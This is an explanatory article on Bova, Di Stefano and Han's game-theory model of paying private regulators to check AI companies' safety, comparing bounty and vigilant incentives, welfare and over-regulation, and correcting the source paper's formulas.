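# Bova, Di Stefano and Han's evolutionary model of private regulators for AI

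## Regulatory markets and the race between AI companies

In a regulatory market, AI companies must hire a licensed private firm to check that they work safely. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how a government should pay these firms so that they invest in catching unsafe work. They conclude that a bounty, paid only when a firm catches unsafe work, fails because companies work safely when their checker is capable, leaving it nothing to catch. They find that a vigilant incentive, which pays the firm every time but takes the money back if it misses an unsafe company, can work.

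The answer comes from a mathematical model that uses no data from real AI companies. The model combines a proposal from legal scholarship with older game theory about companies racing to build a powerful AI system first.

### Clark and Hadfield's proposal

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, began circulating the proposal in December 2019. They gave the first full account in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) and the latest in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), published in the Winter 2026 issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

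In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars, but leaves the methods open. It also licenses private regulators, tests their results against those outcomes, and can suspend or revoke their licences. The private regulators, which may be for-profit or nonprofit, write requirements, build monitoring tools and sell their services to AI companies. The companies must buy from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and switch to another.

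Hadfield and Clark consider an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would grant the licences. At first it would judge applicants against a general principle, roughly that their testing gives high confidence that the model adds nothing to what terrorists could already do. It would add specific metrics as it learned what good testing looks like.

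Regulatory markets are meant to address two complaints about how governments handle AI now. The first is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones as fast as the technology changes, which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit. The second, the democratic deficit, arises when governments hand this work to industry and its standards bodies. These have the engineers, but they also decide questions of value, such as what counts as a biased hiring system, without answering to voters. In a regulatory market, private regulators would do the technical work, with profit as a reason to invest in it, and government would still decide what regulation should achieve.

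In Clark and Hadfield's account, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that misses the government's targets loses its licence. This assumes the government can tell good regulators from poor ones. If it can't, a company has good reason to pick a cheap and lenient regulator.

Clark and Hadfield themselves cite credit rating agencies as a cautionary example. These private firms rate how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s the government began using the ratings to regulate banks, and in 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of a few approved agencies. During the same decade the agencies started charging the issuers of bonds instead of investors, so issuers were paying for ratings that had legal force. Yet the SEC did not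 directly oversee the agencies and had shielded them from lawsuits over wrong ratings. Enron kept a high rating until its bankruptcy in 2001. In 2008 entire classes of securities fell from AAA, the top rating, to junk almost overnight.

Clark and Hadfield's main lesson is that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They cite research on Standard & Poor's, which recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more favorable ratings than its competitors. The problem was worse because Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market, and because so many financial rules referred to the approved agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw approval was hard to believe. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* shows that the issuer-pays problem is still an objection to private regulators for AI.

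Medical device regulation offers a more hopeful precedent. Under a programme that became fully operational in 2017, five countries accept a single audit by a private organisation, and the programme's officials audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. This growth is evidence of demand, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge whether the programme worked.

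### From preprint to journal article

Bova and colleagues assume a licensing system and examine private regulators' financial incentives. They suppose that a good regulator costs more to run than a poor one, and that government can tell the two apart only by what they catch and miss. Regulators in the model are tempted to save money on tools. Companies in the model do not shop around for lenient regulators, a practice that caused much of the damage in credit ratings. The model therefore doesn't test whether a payment that works without this practice would still work with it.

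The preprint is dated 7 March 2023. That July, Bova, Di Stefano and Han published a three-page abstract of it in the proceedings of the Artificial Life conference in Sapporo. Their peer-reviewed version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* on 7 May 2024. *Both eyes open* calls private regulators "auditors", the regulatory market an "auditing ecosystem" and bounty incentives "Adversarial Incentives". The stated reason for choosing "auditors" is that it is more natural to think of them as detecting unsafe behaviour. The model is the same, but a new appendix varies its assumptions one at a time, including the number of companies, the cost of being a good regulator and the speed of learning.

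### Equilibrium and imitation

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what one party gains depends on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Some games have more than one. In a game between two companies, for example, both being safe and both being unsafe might each be an equilibrium, and the definition does not determine which to expect.

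Risk dominance is one way to settle it. Suppose a company has no idea what its rival will do and treats the two options as equally likely. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that pays better on average under that ignorance. Writing π(A,B) for what a player of A earns against a player of B, strategy A risk-dominates B when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

Evolutionary game theory reaches the same inequality without assuming that anybody reasons this way. It starts with a population of players, each with a fixed strategy. From time to time, one player looks at another and may copy its strategy, and is more likely to do so if the other is more successful. The chance of copying is usually given by 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other player's advantage in payoff and β measures how strongly players respond to it. This chance is 50% when β = 0, whatever the payoffs, and about 73% when β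 = 0.1 and d = 10.

Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy. If these switches are very rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The population then spends nearly all its time in states where everyone uses the same strategy, and the modeller can calculate the share of time it spends in each. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one is more likely to spread from a single player to everyone when the population is large.

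Bova argues that companies unsure of a new technology's value will experiment and imitate high performers, but concedes in a footnote that large companies may be more forward-looking. The article defends imitation as a useful first approximation, which seems fair as long as the resulting percentages are not read as forecasts.

### The race without regulators

The race comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which the later work cites by its 2020 publication date. Two companies compete for a prize B, which stands for supremacy in some domain of AI. Reaching it safely takes W rounds of development. A safe company pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two companies also share a small income b in proportion to their speeds.

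If one company is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one finishes first and takes the whole prize. If both are safe or both are unsafe, they split it. An unsafe company also faces a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

Payoffs are averages per round. In the paper's main example, the prize B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an income b of 4 and a safety cost c of 1. Because b and c are so small by comparison, the table omits them. Its values are derived from the paper's payoffs and given in units of B/(2W), which is what each of two safe companies earns.

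| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company earns | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe company earns | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

The factor s appears because an unsafe winner collects the same prize in less time. The factor 1 − p_r is the chance of escaping disaster, and the factor 2 appears because an unsafe company facing a safe one does not have to share the prize.

Two thresholds follow. Companies are jointly better off if both are safe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to

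p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For the second threshold, put the four payoffs into the test for risk dominance. Safety wins when 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), that is, when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second number is always higher than the first. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the companies would do better if all were safe but learn to be unsafe.

If s = 1.5, a company that skips safety work is 50% faster, and the zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to one of 0.78. At a risk of 0.6, two safe companies earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.6 each, so both companies do better when both are safe. But if one of two safe companies defects, it earns 1.2 and its rival earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. From a risk of about 0.67 upwards, a company no longer gains by defecting against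 a safe rival, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium too. Learning still favours unsafe behaviour until 0.78, because a safe company earns nothing against an unsafe rival. Putting b and c back in, with no chance of detection, barely changes the boundaries, which become 0.34 and 0.78.

Above the zone, companies learn to be safe without help. Below it, speed gives the better outcome by the model's measure, so a regulator who slows companies down does harm (over-regulation). The zone's boundaries depend heavily on the speed advantage, s. The zone stretches from 0.09 to 0.70 when s is 1.1, but narrows to between 0.75 and 0.92 when s is 4.

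Those are very high probabilities of disaster. The lower boundary, 1 − 1/s, is based on a measure of welfare that includes only the companies' earnings. If a disaster also hurt the public, safety would be worth having at lower risks than that.

The upper boundary also depends on a modelling choice. When an unsafe company beats a safe one and then meets disaster, neither gets the prize. If the safe company inherited it instead, the upper boundary for s = 1.5 would fall to about 0.54 by the same arithmetic. Adding competitors raises the boundary. With five companies, Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone extends from 0.33 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one company willing to cut corners.

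The result also depends on the race being short and the prize large. When the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, the conflict can reverse, and companies learn to be safe even where taking risks would leave them better off. Bova and colleagues study only short races.

Bova and colleagues misprint the conditions under which safety is risk-dominant and under which society prefers it. They write p for 1 − p_r, the chance of escaping disaster, and give the conditions as p > 1/(3s) and p > 1/s respectively, but both inequalities should be reversed. As printed, the second implies that society prefers safety only when disaster is unlikely. The 2024 article repeats the error. The original race paper states the conditions correctly, and so does *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which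 uses the same shorthand p. The error seems limited to that sentence, since the captions in the 2024 article place the two threshold lines in the correct order.

The original race has a crude form of policing, in which an unsafe company runs some chance of exposure each round and loses that round's income if exposed. With a large prize this makes no difference to either threshold, because losing a share of 4 matters little to a company pursuing a prize worth 100 a round. Bova and colleagues make the penalty heavier by forcing a company that is caught to slow down, which means it may lose the prize.

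## How companies and regulators respond to the two payments

Bova and colleagues add private regulators to the race. A regulator chooses to be high-quality (HQ) and pay for good detection tools, or low-quality (LQ) and save the money. Companies see this choice before they decide whether to work safely. They can be always safe (AS), always unsafe (AU) or conditionally safe (VS), working safely under an HQ regulator and unsafely under an LQ one.

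In the main example, an HQ regulator catches an unsafe company with probability p_h = 0.6, and an LQ regulator never does (p_l = 0). A caught company must slow to a fraction φ of the safe speed, which is half in this example. Because AI development is unpredictable, the caught company can still win against a safe rival, with probability φ/(1 + φ), or one in three.

### What companies do under each regulator

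The example is in the dilemma zone, with a disaster risk of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5. The prize is worth 100 per round and safety costs 1. The table gives a company's average earnings per round, calculated from the paper's formulas without the small income b.

| | LQ regulator, safe rival | LQ regulator, unsafe rival | HQ regulator, safe rival | HQ regulator, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
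| Safe company earns | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe company earns | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

An unsafe company earns 44 against a safe rival under an HQ regulator. It has a 0.4 chance of escaping detection and then a 0.4 chance of escaping disaster, and it collects the prize 1.5 times as fast, which contributes 0.4 × 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 24. If the regulator catches it, which has a probability of 0.6, the company still wins one time in three, which adds 20.

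Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by being unsafe under an LQ regulator and more by being safe under an HQ regulator. The payoff changes most for a safe company with an unsafe rival. It earns −1 under an LQ regulator, because it pays for safety and loses the race, but 39 under an HQ regulator. The HQ regulator catches and slows the rival often enough for the safe company to win 40% of the time.

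The figures 60 and 44 are based on a correction to the paper's payoff formula. Both versions of the paper omit the factor s from the unsafe company's payoff against a safe rival. The factor is needed in the original race model by Han and colleagues because an unsafe winner collects the prize sooner. Without it, the 60 would be 40, and the upper boundary of the dilemma zone at this speed advantage would be about 0.71 instead of 0.78, but companies in this example would still learn to be unsafe under an LQ regulator.

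### What regulators earn

Before any government payment, an HQ regulator loses 1 for each company it oversees (r_h = −1) and an LQ regulator breaks even (r_l = 0). The government payment (g) is 1.2. Putting these values into the paper's formulas gives each regulator's earnings.

| | Bounty, HQ | Bounty, LQ | Vigilant, HQ | Vigilant, LQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
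| Companies always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Companies conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When every company is unsafe, an HQ regulator expects g·p_h = 0.72 from a bounty but only g·p_h² = 0.43 from a vigilant incentive. p_h is presumably squared because two companies race each other and the regulator keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both.

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. Companies in this example do best by being safe under an HQ regulator and unsafe under an LQ one, which is the VS strategy. A regulator that foresees this only needs to compare the entries in the bottom row. It earns 0 under either payment if it doesn't invest. Investing earns it −1 with a bounty, so it stays LQ and the companies are unsafe. With a vigilant incentive, investing earns it 0.2, so it becomes HQ and the companies are safe.

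The vigilant incentive works in this way whenever r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l², or

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

Here the right-hand side is 1, so the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator. If LQ regulators caught 30% of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.10, because LQ regulators would sometimes keep the money too.

A flat payment to every regulator would change nothing, because it would raise the earnings of HQ and LQ regulators by the same amount and leave the gap of 1 between them. The vigilant incentive works like a flat payment as long as companies are safe, but an LQ regulator with VS companies loses it.

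### Learning by imitation

Bova and colleagues also ask whether regulators and companies would reach these outcomes by imitation, without predicting each other's responses. In their model, 50 regulators copy one another and 50 companies do the same. New strategies are so rare that only one population changes at a time. The market therefore moves between six states, in each of which all regulators share one strategy (HQ or LQ) and all companies share one (AS, AU or VS).

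How often it moves depends on the fixation probability, which is the chance that one newcomer's strategy spreads to its whole population. If the newcomer earns a constant amount d more than the others, this is

(1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−Zβd)),

where Z is the size of the population and β is the learning rate. For a newcomer with no advantage it is 1/Z, which is 0.02 here.

The captions in both versions of the paper give a single learning rate of 0.02. If regulators learned at that rate, a strategy with an advantage of 0.2 would barely beat chance, with a fixation probability of 0.022 against 0.020. A loss of 1 would also not reliably eliminate HQ regulators under a bounty, although the paper finds that none of them invest. In the 2024 appendix, Bova and colleagues explain that they chose a rate for each population so that a player has a 90% chance of copying a peer who earns one standard deviation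 more. Company payoffs vary by tens or hundreds and regulator payoffs by about 1, so regulators must have a far higher rate. The rule gives a rate of roughly 4 for the six vigilant payoffs above. At that rate, a strategy with an advantage of 0.2 spreads about 55% of the time.

Suppose regulators start out HQ under a bounty. Companies learn to be AS or VS, so the regulators find nothing to catch, stop investing and become LQ. AS companies then find it more profitable to be unsafe, and become AU or VS. The market drifts between LQ-AU and LQ-VS because AU and VS companies behave identically under an LQ regulator, and regulators have no reason to invest in either state.

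Under the vigilant incentive, the market can leave LQ-VS. A regulator that invests in that state keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while the others earn 0, so HQ spreads and the companies become safe. The market spends most of its time in the resulting state, HQ-VS.

The market does not stay there forever, because AS and VS companies behave identically under an HQ regulator, so AS can replace VS by chance. An LQ regulator then earns 1.2 and an HQ regulator only 0.2, so regulators give up their tools and companies become unsafe again. If the companies become VS, regulators soon reinvest. If they become AU, an HQ regulator would lose 0.57, so the market stays in that state until companies drift from AU to VS.

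Under the vigilant incentive, with learning rates of 4 for regulators and 0.02 for companies, the paper's payoffs imply that the market spends about 62% of its time in HQ-VS and 32% in LQ-AU. Companies are unsafe about 35% of the time, compared with almost always under a bounty. The result assumes that companies can observe their regulator's quality for free. If they had to pay to observe it, AS would have an advantage over VS under HQ regulators, as would AU under LQ regulators. Both advantages would make the safe state less durable.

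Bova and colleagues expect a much larger payment to move the market out of LQ-AU, and their appendix shows HQ regulators spreading among AU companies when g = 2. Their printed formulas don't produce this result, because an HQ regulator facing AU companies would need a payment above 1/p_h², or 2.78. If the formula used p_h instead of its square, 1.67 would be enough, and the simulations may have used that version.

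When the model has about ten companies instead of 50, their behaviour is noisier, and fewer regulators invest within the dilemma zone, where they are most needed. This weakens the case for applying the result to the most advanced AI, which few companies build. Cutting the number of regulators to ten makes no difference, though the model leaves out competition between them.

### Larger bounties and mixed payments

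With a bounty of g = 1.2, an HQ regulator would collect only 0.72 on average even if every company were unsafe, which would not cover its extra cost of 1. It would need a bounty above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This comparison therefore can't show by itself that bounties fail because companies adapt.

Bova and colleagues reply that spending more on the bounty would not help, and the payoffs support this. With a bounty of 2, HQ regulators earn 0.2 when companies are AU, so they invest. Companies then switch to AS or VS, which leaves regulators with no unsafe companies to catch, so they stop investing. The market eventually reaches LQ-VS, where any regulator that invests loses 1 regardless of the bounty's size, because its companies immediately behave safely. With the same learning rates as before, companies are still unsafe about 95% of the time.

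The 2024 appendix also tests mixtures of the two payments. The market collapses if bounties make up 20% of the total payment, but survives if they make up 10%. When companies are VS, an HQ regulator never collects a bounty, so only the vigilant part gives it a reason to invest. A 20% bounty share reduces that part from 1.2 to 0.96, which is less than the cost gap of 1, while a 10% share leaves 1.08. The threshold is a share of about 17%. With a total payment of 1.5, a 20% bounty share would leave 1.2 for the vigilant part, and regulators would still have reason to invest.

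Bova and colleagues give two further reasons to avoid bounties, neither drawn from the model. Regulators with nothing to catch might invent or exaggerate violations, and bounties might turn companies and regulators into adversaries. Bova and colleagues also warn that a bounty can arise without government payment, for example if regulators win business through a reputation for catching violations.

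Bova, Di Stefano and Han do not extend the argument to ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its own systems. The company wants these reports, and its main burden is the time it takes to fix the flaws. That would change if a regulator punished companies based on what the outsiders found.

### If companies cannot see a regulator's quality

The vigilant incentive owes its advantage to the order of moves. Suppose that companies cannot tell HQ regulators from LQ ones, and that each race has unsafe companies with probability q whichever kind of regulator oversees it. An HQ regulator's advantage over an LQ one is then

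g·q·p_h − 1 under a bounty, and g·q·p_h² − 1 under a vigilant incentive.

The vigilant incentive is now slightly worse than the bounty. Like a flat payment, it pays both kinds of regulator when companies are safe, so a regulator has a reason to invest only when companies are unsafe. If half of all races were unsafe, a bounty would have to exceed 3.33 to make investing worthwhile, and a vigilant payment would have to exceed 5.56. Neither payment can keep companies safe permanently, because the HQ regulator's advantage approaches −1 as q, the share of unsafe races, approaches zero.

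The model therefore depends on companies knowing something that the government does not. This is somewhat plausible, since a company learns how demanding a regulator's tests are by going through them. But a company that misjudges its regulator may act unsafely under a good one or safely under a poor one, and either mistake weakens the link between investment and payment.

Economists have studied the same question in the inspection game, where an inspector decides whether to check and the other player decides whether to break a rule. If they move at the same time, neither can settle on one choice. Offences then occur at the rate that makes checking just worth the inspector's effort, so a bigger reward for catching offenders lowers that rate. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) lets the inspector move first and finds instead that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase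 offences. Bova and colleagues' regulators also move first, and their result on bounties is similar.

### Earlier economics of paying enforcers

Becker and Stigler considered both rewarding catches and penalising failures in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). In a passage that *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes, they describe an incentive that "penalizes malfeasance and other signs of weak enforcement", but prefer one that rewards success. Bova and colleagues instead favour penalising failures.

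The vigilant incentive closely resembles one in Becker and Stigler's work on bribery, which Olken summarises in *Corruption Lecture*. An enforcer who is caught taking a bribe loses their wage and gets only what they could earn elsewhere. The enforcer therefore has something to lose, as an LQ regulator does when it misses an unsafe company.

A more general model supports the warning about bounties but softens it. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, consider an authority that can see only how many offenders its inspector catches, while potential offenders know their chance of detection. In their simplest example, a share 1 − p of people offend when that chance is p, so the inspector catches p(1 − p) of the population. The inspector catches 21% of the population at a detection rate of either 30% or 70%, and chooses 30% because it takes less effort. Catches peak at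 a detection rate of 50%, when half the population still offends, so even unlimited rewards for catches cannot raise the rate above 50%.

In Buechel and Muehlheusser's model, bounties lead to some monitoring but too little, whereas in Bova and colleagues' model they lead to almost none. The results differ because Buechel and Muehlheusser's offenders vary in how much they gain from an offence, so some still offend under good monitoring and can be caught. The AI companies in Bova and colleagues' model all face the same payoffs, and an HQ regulator deters them all, leaving none to catch. If some companies had more to gain from cutting corners than others, bounties would probably work better than the paper suggests.

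A laboratory experiment fits this reading. In *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large*, Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022) tested 447 participants in Paris, using the same order of moves. An enforcer could pay 50 points for a 50% chance of detecting theft. A second player saw that decision and could then take up to 500 points from a third, keeping half, at the risk of a 250-point fine. More enforcers paid for detection when they received the fine than when they received a flat payment. Theft remained profitable even when enforcers paid for detection, since a thief who took everything gained 250 points and expected to lose 125 in fines. The enforcers therefore had offenders to catch, unlike HQ regulators in the dilemma zone once companies have adapted.

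## Detection rates, penalties and the risk of over-regulation

A vigilant incentive that makes companies safe can still leave them worse off, because safe companies are slower and speed has a high value in the model. How strictly a government should regulate depends on how welfare is defined in the model.

### What counts as welfare

Bova and colleagues assume that society prefers safety when the companies earn more in total by being safe. In the basic race, two unsafe companies each earn s(1 − p_r) times as much as two safe companies would, where s is the speed advantage of being unsafe and p_r is the risk of disaster. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, they earn 1.2 times as much, so over-regulation that made both companies safe would reduce their earnings by a sixth.

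Speed matters this much because the model averages earnings per round. Unsafe companies win the same prize sooner, which is worth more if they can go straight on to another race. If the prize counted only once, safety would cost two companies about 2% of it in the main example, and they would be better off being safe whenever the risk of disaster was above roughly 2%.

The welfare figures appear to leave out the government's payments. The stated measure covers only companies, and Bova and colleagues attribute the fall in welfare at high payments to over-regulation, not expense. They leave a fuller study of costs and benefits to future work. If payments and earnings are in the same units, the omission hardly matters in the main example, where the government pays 1.2 per company and a safe company earns 49 per round. But Bova and colleagues simply set the extra cost of being a good regulator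 at 1, so the example doesn't show what good testing would cost.

### The detection rate that matches welfare

When an HQ regulator catches a larger share of unsafe companies, companies learn to be safe at a lower disaster risk. By this welfare measure, the ideal detection rate makes companies switch to safe behaviour at the lower edge of the dilemma zone, where p_r = 1 − 1/s. Bova and colleagues estimate this rate from a graph at around 0.6.

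The payoffs give it directly. Leave out the small income b and the safety cost c, and measure earnings in units of B/W, the prize per round. Under an HQ regulator,

- a safe company earns 1/2 against a safe rival and p_h/(1 + φ) against an unsafe one;
- an unsafe company earns s(1 − p_r)(1 − p_h) + p_hφ/(1 + φ) against a safe rival and s(1 − p_r)(1 − p_h²)/2 against an unsafe one.

The last expression follows a footnote in the paper, under which two unsafe companies earn nothing if the regulator catches both. At the lower edge of the zone, s(1 − p_r) = 1. Safety and unsafety are then equally likely to spread when

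1/2 + p_h/(1 + φ) = (1 − p_h) + p_hφ/(1 + φ) + (1 − p_h²)/2,

which simplifies to

p_h² + 4p_h/(1 + φ) − 2 = 0.

With φ = 0.5, the solution is 0.61, close to the value from the graph. (The printed payoff table leaves two caught companies a small share of the prize, despite the footnote, and this would raise the answer to 0.65.)

The ideal detection rate does not depend on the speed advantage, so the same rate suits fast and slow markets. This holds only if the unsafe company's payoff against a safe rival includes the factor s, which both versions omit. Without it, the ideal rate would be 0.53 at a speed advantage of 1.5 and 0.33 at 4. The simulations therefore probably included the factor.

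The next table shows the disaster risk above which companies learn to be safe under an HQ regulator, calculated from the same payoffs with φ = 0.5.

| Detection rate | Speed advantage 1.5 | Speed advantage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | safe at any risk | 0.50 |
| Welfare favours safety above | 0.33 | 0.75 |

At a detection rate of 0.8, companies with the smaller speed advantage work safely even when there is no danger, because the penalty alone outweighs what they gain from speed. Their regulators would still earn a vigilant incentive for this.

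### How hard to penalise a caught company

The ideal detection rate depends on the penalty. The equation gives 0.45 if a caught company has to leave the race (φ = 0) and 0.73 if it only has to slow to the speed of a safe company (φ = 1). Above 0.73, even the lightest penalty in the model makes companies act safely too often.

Bova and colleagues chose φ = 0.5 as a compromise. Harsher penalties let the scheme raise welfare over a wider range of detection rates, including the low rates they think regulators are likely to achieve. But they consider a complete ban implausible, because well-established companies are very hard to remove from a market. Their example is Microsoft, which faced legal penalties for anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. A regulator could more realistically slow a company down with extra security checks and a requirement to follow past and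 present safety guidance. They would still consider a shutdown for truly reckless behaviour.

If regulators caught too many companies, the government could tell them to check less often, as with spot checks in airline security. Bova and colleagues are wary of skipping checks on AI and suggest lighter penalties instead, as long as the company still fixes the problem.

Companies in Bova and colleagues' model face only penalties, not rewards. An earlier model of punishment and reward by Han and colleagues had linked strong penalties to over-regulation. In that model, safe companies could slow down unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. Highly effective punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but also at low risks, where speed was better for everyone. Rewards that sped up safe companies did not cause this problem, though they were usually less effective in the zone.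 Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the level of risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

### How much to pay regulators

Welfare rises sharply once the payment g exceeds 1, the point at which investing becomes profitable for a regulator whose companies are conditionally safe. Welfare falls again at much higher payments.

These are averages over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and disaster risks from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. The formulas for the dilemma zone's edges put about 60% of the combinations below the zone, 27% in it and 13% above it. The averages therefore heavily weight cases where regulation can only slow down useful work, and a government that thought high risks were more likely would want to pay more.

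High payments do harm because they keep regulators strict even when strictness doesn't make companies safer. In the main example, an HQ regulator whose companies are always unsafe loses money if the payment is below 2.78, so regulators in that position stop investing. At higher payments, they keep catching companies and slowing them down.

In the main example, with the learning rates used earlier, raising the payment from 1.2 to 2 reduces the share of time that companies are unsafe only from 35% to 33%. Raising it to 3, which crosses that threshold, reduces the share to about 7%, because regulators now invest even among companies that are always unsafe.

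In a market with a speed advantage of 4 and a disaster risk of 0.5, companies are better off unsafe. A payment of 3 would keep the market's regulators high-quality almost all the time, but the companies would stay unsafe, and detection by the regulators would reduce their earnings by 36%.

The line may be at 1.67, which would fit Bova and colleagues' result in the 2024 appendix for a payment of 2. A government would then have much less room between paying too little and paying too much. The appendix example is a poor test of over-regulation because safety is the better outcome at its disaster risk of 0.8, which is just above the dilemma zone.

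Bova and colleagues suggest keeping the payment low and adding voluntary safety agreements, which companies sign knowing that violators will be punished. Regulators could enforce these agreements as well as the government's targets, which would still apply to every company.

### Risks to other companies and to the public

Whether a regulatory market is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much time companies save by skipping safety work. In 2023 Bova and colleagues illustrated this with large language models such as GPT-3. They assumed that the risk of a disaster from misinformation was centred on 50%, and that companies would develop these models about four times as fast if they didn't first have to stop them from confidently making things up. At that speed advantage, the dilemma zone covers risks from 75% to 92%. Most of the cases they considered fall outside that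 range, so they expected a regulatory market to lead mainly to over-regulation.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han call the example purely illustrative, and its conclusion depends on the factor of four. At the same risk, any speed advantage below 2 would put the market inside the zone. They add in a footnote that if faster development is also riskier, many more cases fall inside the zone.

The example also assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Bova and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. In the first, a disaster affects every company, perhaps because the public turns against AI. They find that the dilemma zone then grows, regulators deter unsafe work more easily, and the market is much more likely to raise welfare.

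Bova, Di Stefano and Han don't print the new payoffs, but one natural reading is that two unsafe companies keep their gains only if both avoid disaster, which has probability (1 − p_r)². On that reading, the lower edge of the zone falls from 0.33 to 0.18 at a speed advantage of 1.5, and from 0.75 to 0.50 at a speed advantage of 4. The language-model example would be on the edge.

The result depends on how the risk is shared. In the original race model, Han and colleagues let one company's disaster destroy a safe rival's earnings, and the zone did not move. In a short race, a safe company with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it has little left to lose.

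The second change adds public harm to the model. Bova and colleagues find that regulatory markets do significantly better if this harm is, for example, 20% as large as the benefit of getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible. If the harm is large enough, over-regulation stops being an important concern, and higher payments and detection rates become justifiable.

Again there is no printed formula. Suppose that each disaster costs the public a fraction h of what a successful unsafe company earns. Safety is then better above a risk of

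(1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

At a speed advantage of 4, public harm equal to 20% of the company's potential gain lowers this threshold from 0.75 to 0.63, and harm equal to 50% lowers it to 0.50. A disaster with harm of ten times the gain would lower it to 0.07. For the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers, the model would give little reason to fear over-regulation.

But companies would behave as before, because they don't bear the harm. In the language-model example, the earlier table shows that regulators would need a detection rate of about 0.8 to make companies safe.

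### Fines, cheaper detection and fewer companies

One way to strengthen the scheme is to fine regulators that negligently fail to prevent a disaster. In the 2024 appendix, a fine of 5, about four times the payment, eliminates LQ regulators at all but the lowest risks. Under the vigilant incentive alone, an LQ regulator whose companies are always unsafe has already lost its payment and has nothing more to lose. Bova and colleagues think these fines could be much smaller than those needed to sway AI companies, because regulators can't win the prize. They would reserve high fines for technologies that could seriously harm the public, and they warn that if good regulators risked large fines too, there might be no regulators at all.

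The scheme weakens as LQ regulators get better at detecting unsafe companies, and a payment of 1.2 stops working once they catch more than 41% of them. This is partly desirable, because better checks add less when cheap ones already work fairly well. By choosing the payment, the government implicitly decides when better checks are no longer worth paying for.

The appendix also reports results for a lower extra cost of being a good regulator. When that cost is zero, HQ regulators become the norm both inside and outside the dilemma zone. The market therefore avoids over-regulation at low risk only when good regulation is expensive.

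Having few AI companies weakens the scheme more. With ten companies instead of 50 in the main example, the share of time that regulators are HQ falls from about 63% to 44%, and companies are unsafe about 52% of the time instead of 35%. These figures are calculated from the paper's payoffs with the same learning rates. Bova and colleagues also find fewer HQ regulators where risks are high, and they conclude that the scheme may not be enough to protect society from large companies' AI systems. This analysis leaves out collusion, which they think is more likely when there are few companies.

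### Comparison with direct regulation

Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that inspects companies itself. They give the government the same detection rate of 0.6 and assume that it is always strict. Unlike the market, the government eliminates unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it causes a massive loss of welfare outside that zone.

The two cases above show the size of the trade-off. The table gives the companies' average earnings, scaled so that each of two safe companies earns 1. The figures are calculated from the paper's payoffs, again leaving out b and c.

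| | In the dilemma zone (s = 1.5, risk 0.6) | Below the zone (s = 4, risk 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Market, payment of 1.2 | 0.86 | 1.96 |
| Market, payment of 3 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Government, always strict | 1.00 | 1.28 |

With the lower payment, the market gets most of the benefit in the first case and does almost no damage in the second, where regulators are HQ only about 5% of the time. This makes the lower payment attractive to a government that doesn't know which case it faces. Bova and colleagues think governments are usually in that position, citing the Collingridge dilemma, which says that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is established, and by then it is hard to control. With the higher payment, the market behaves much like the strict government.

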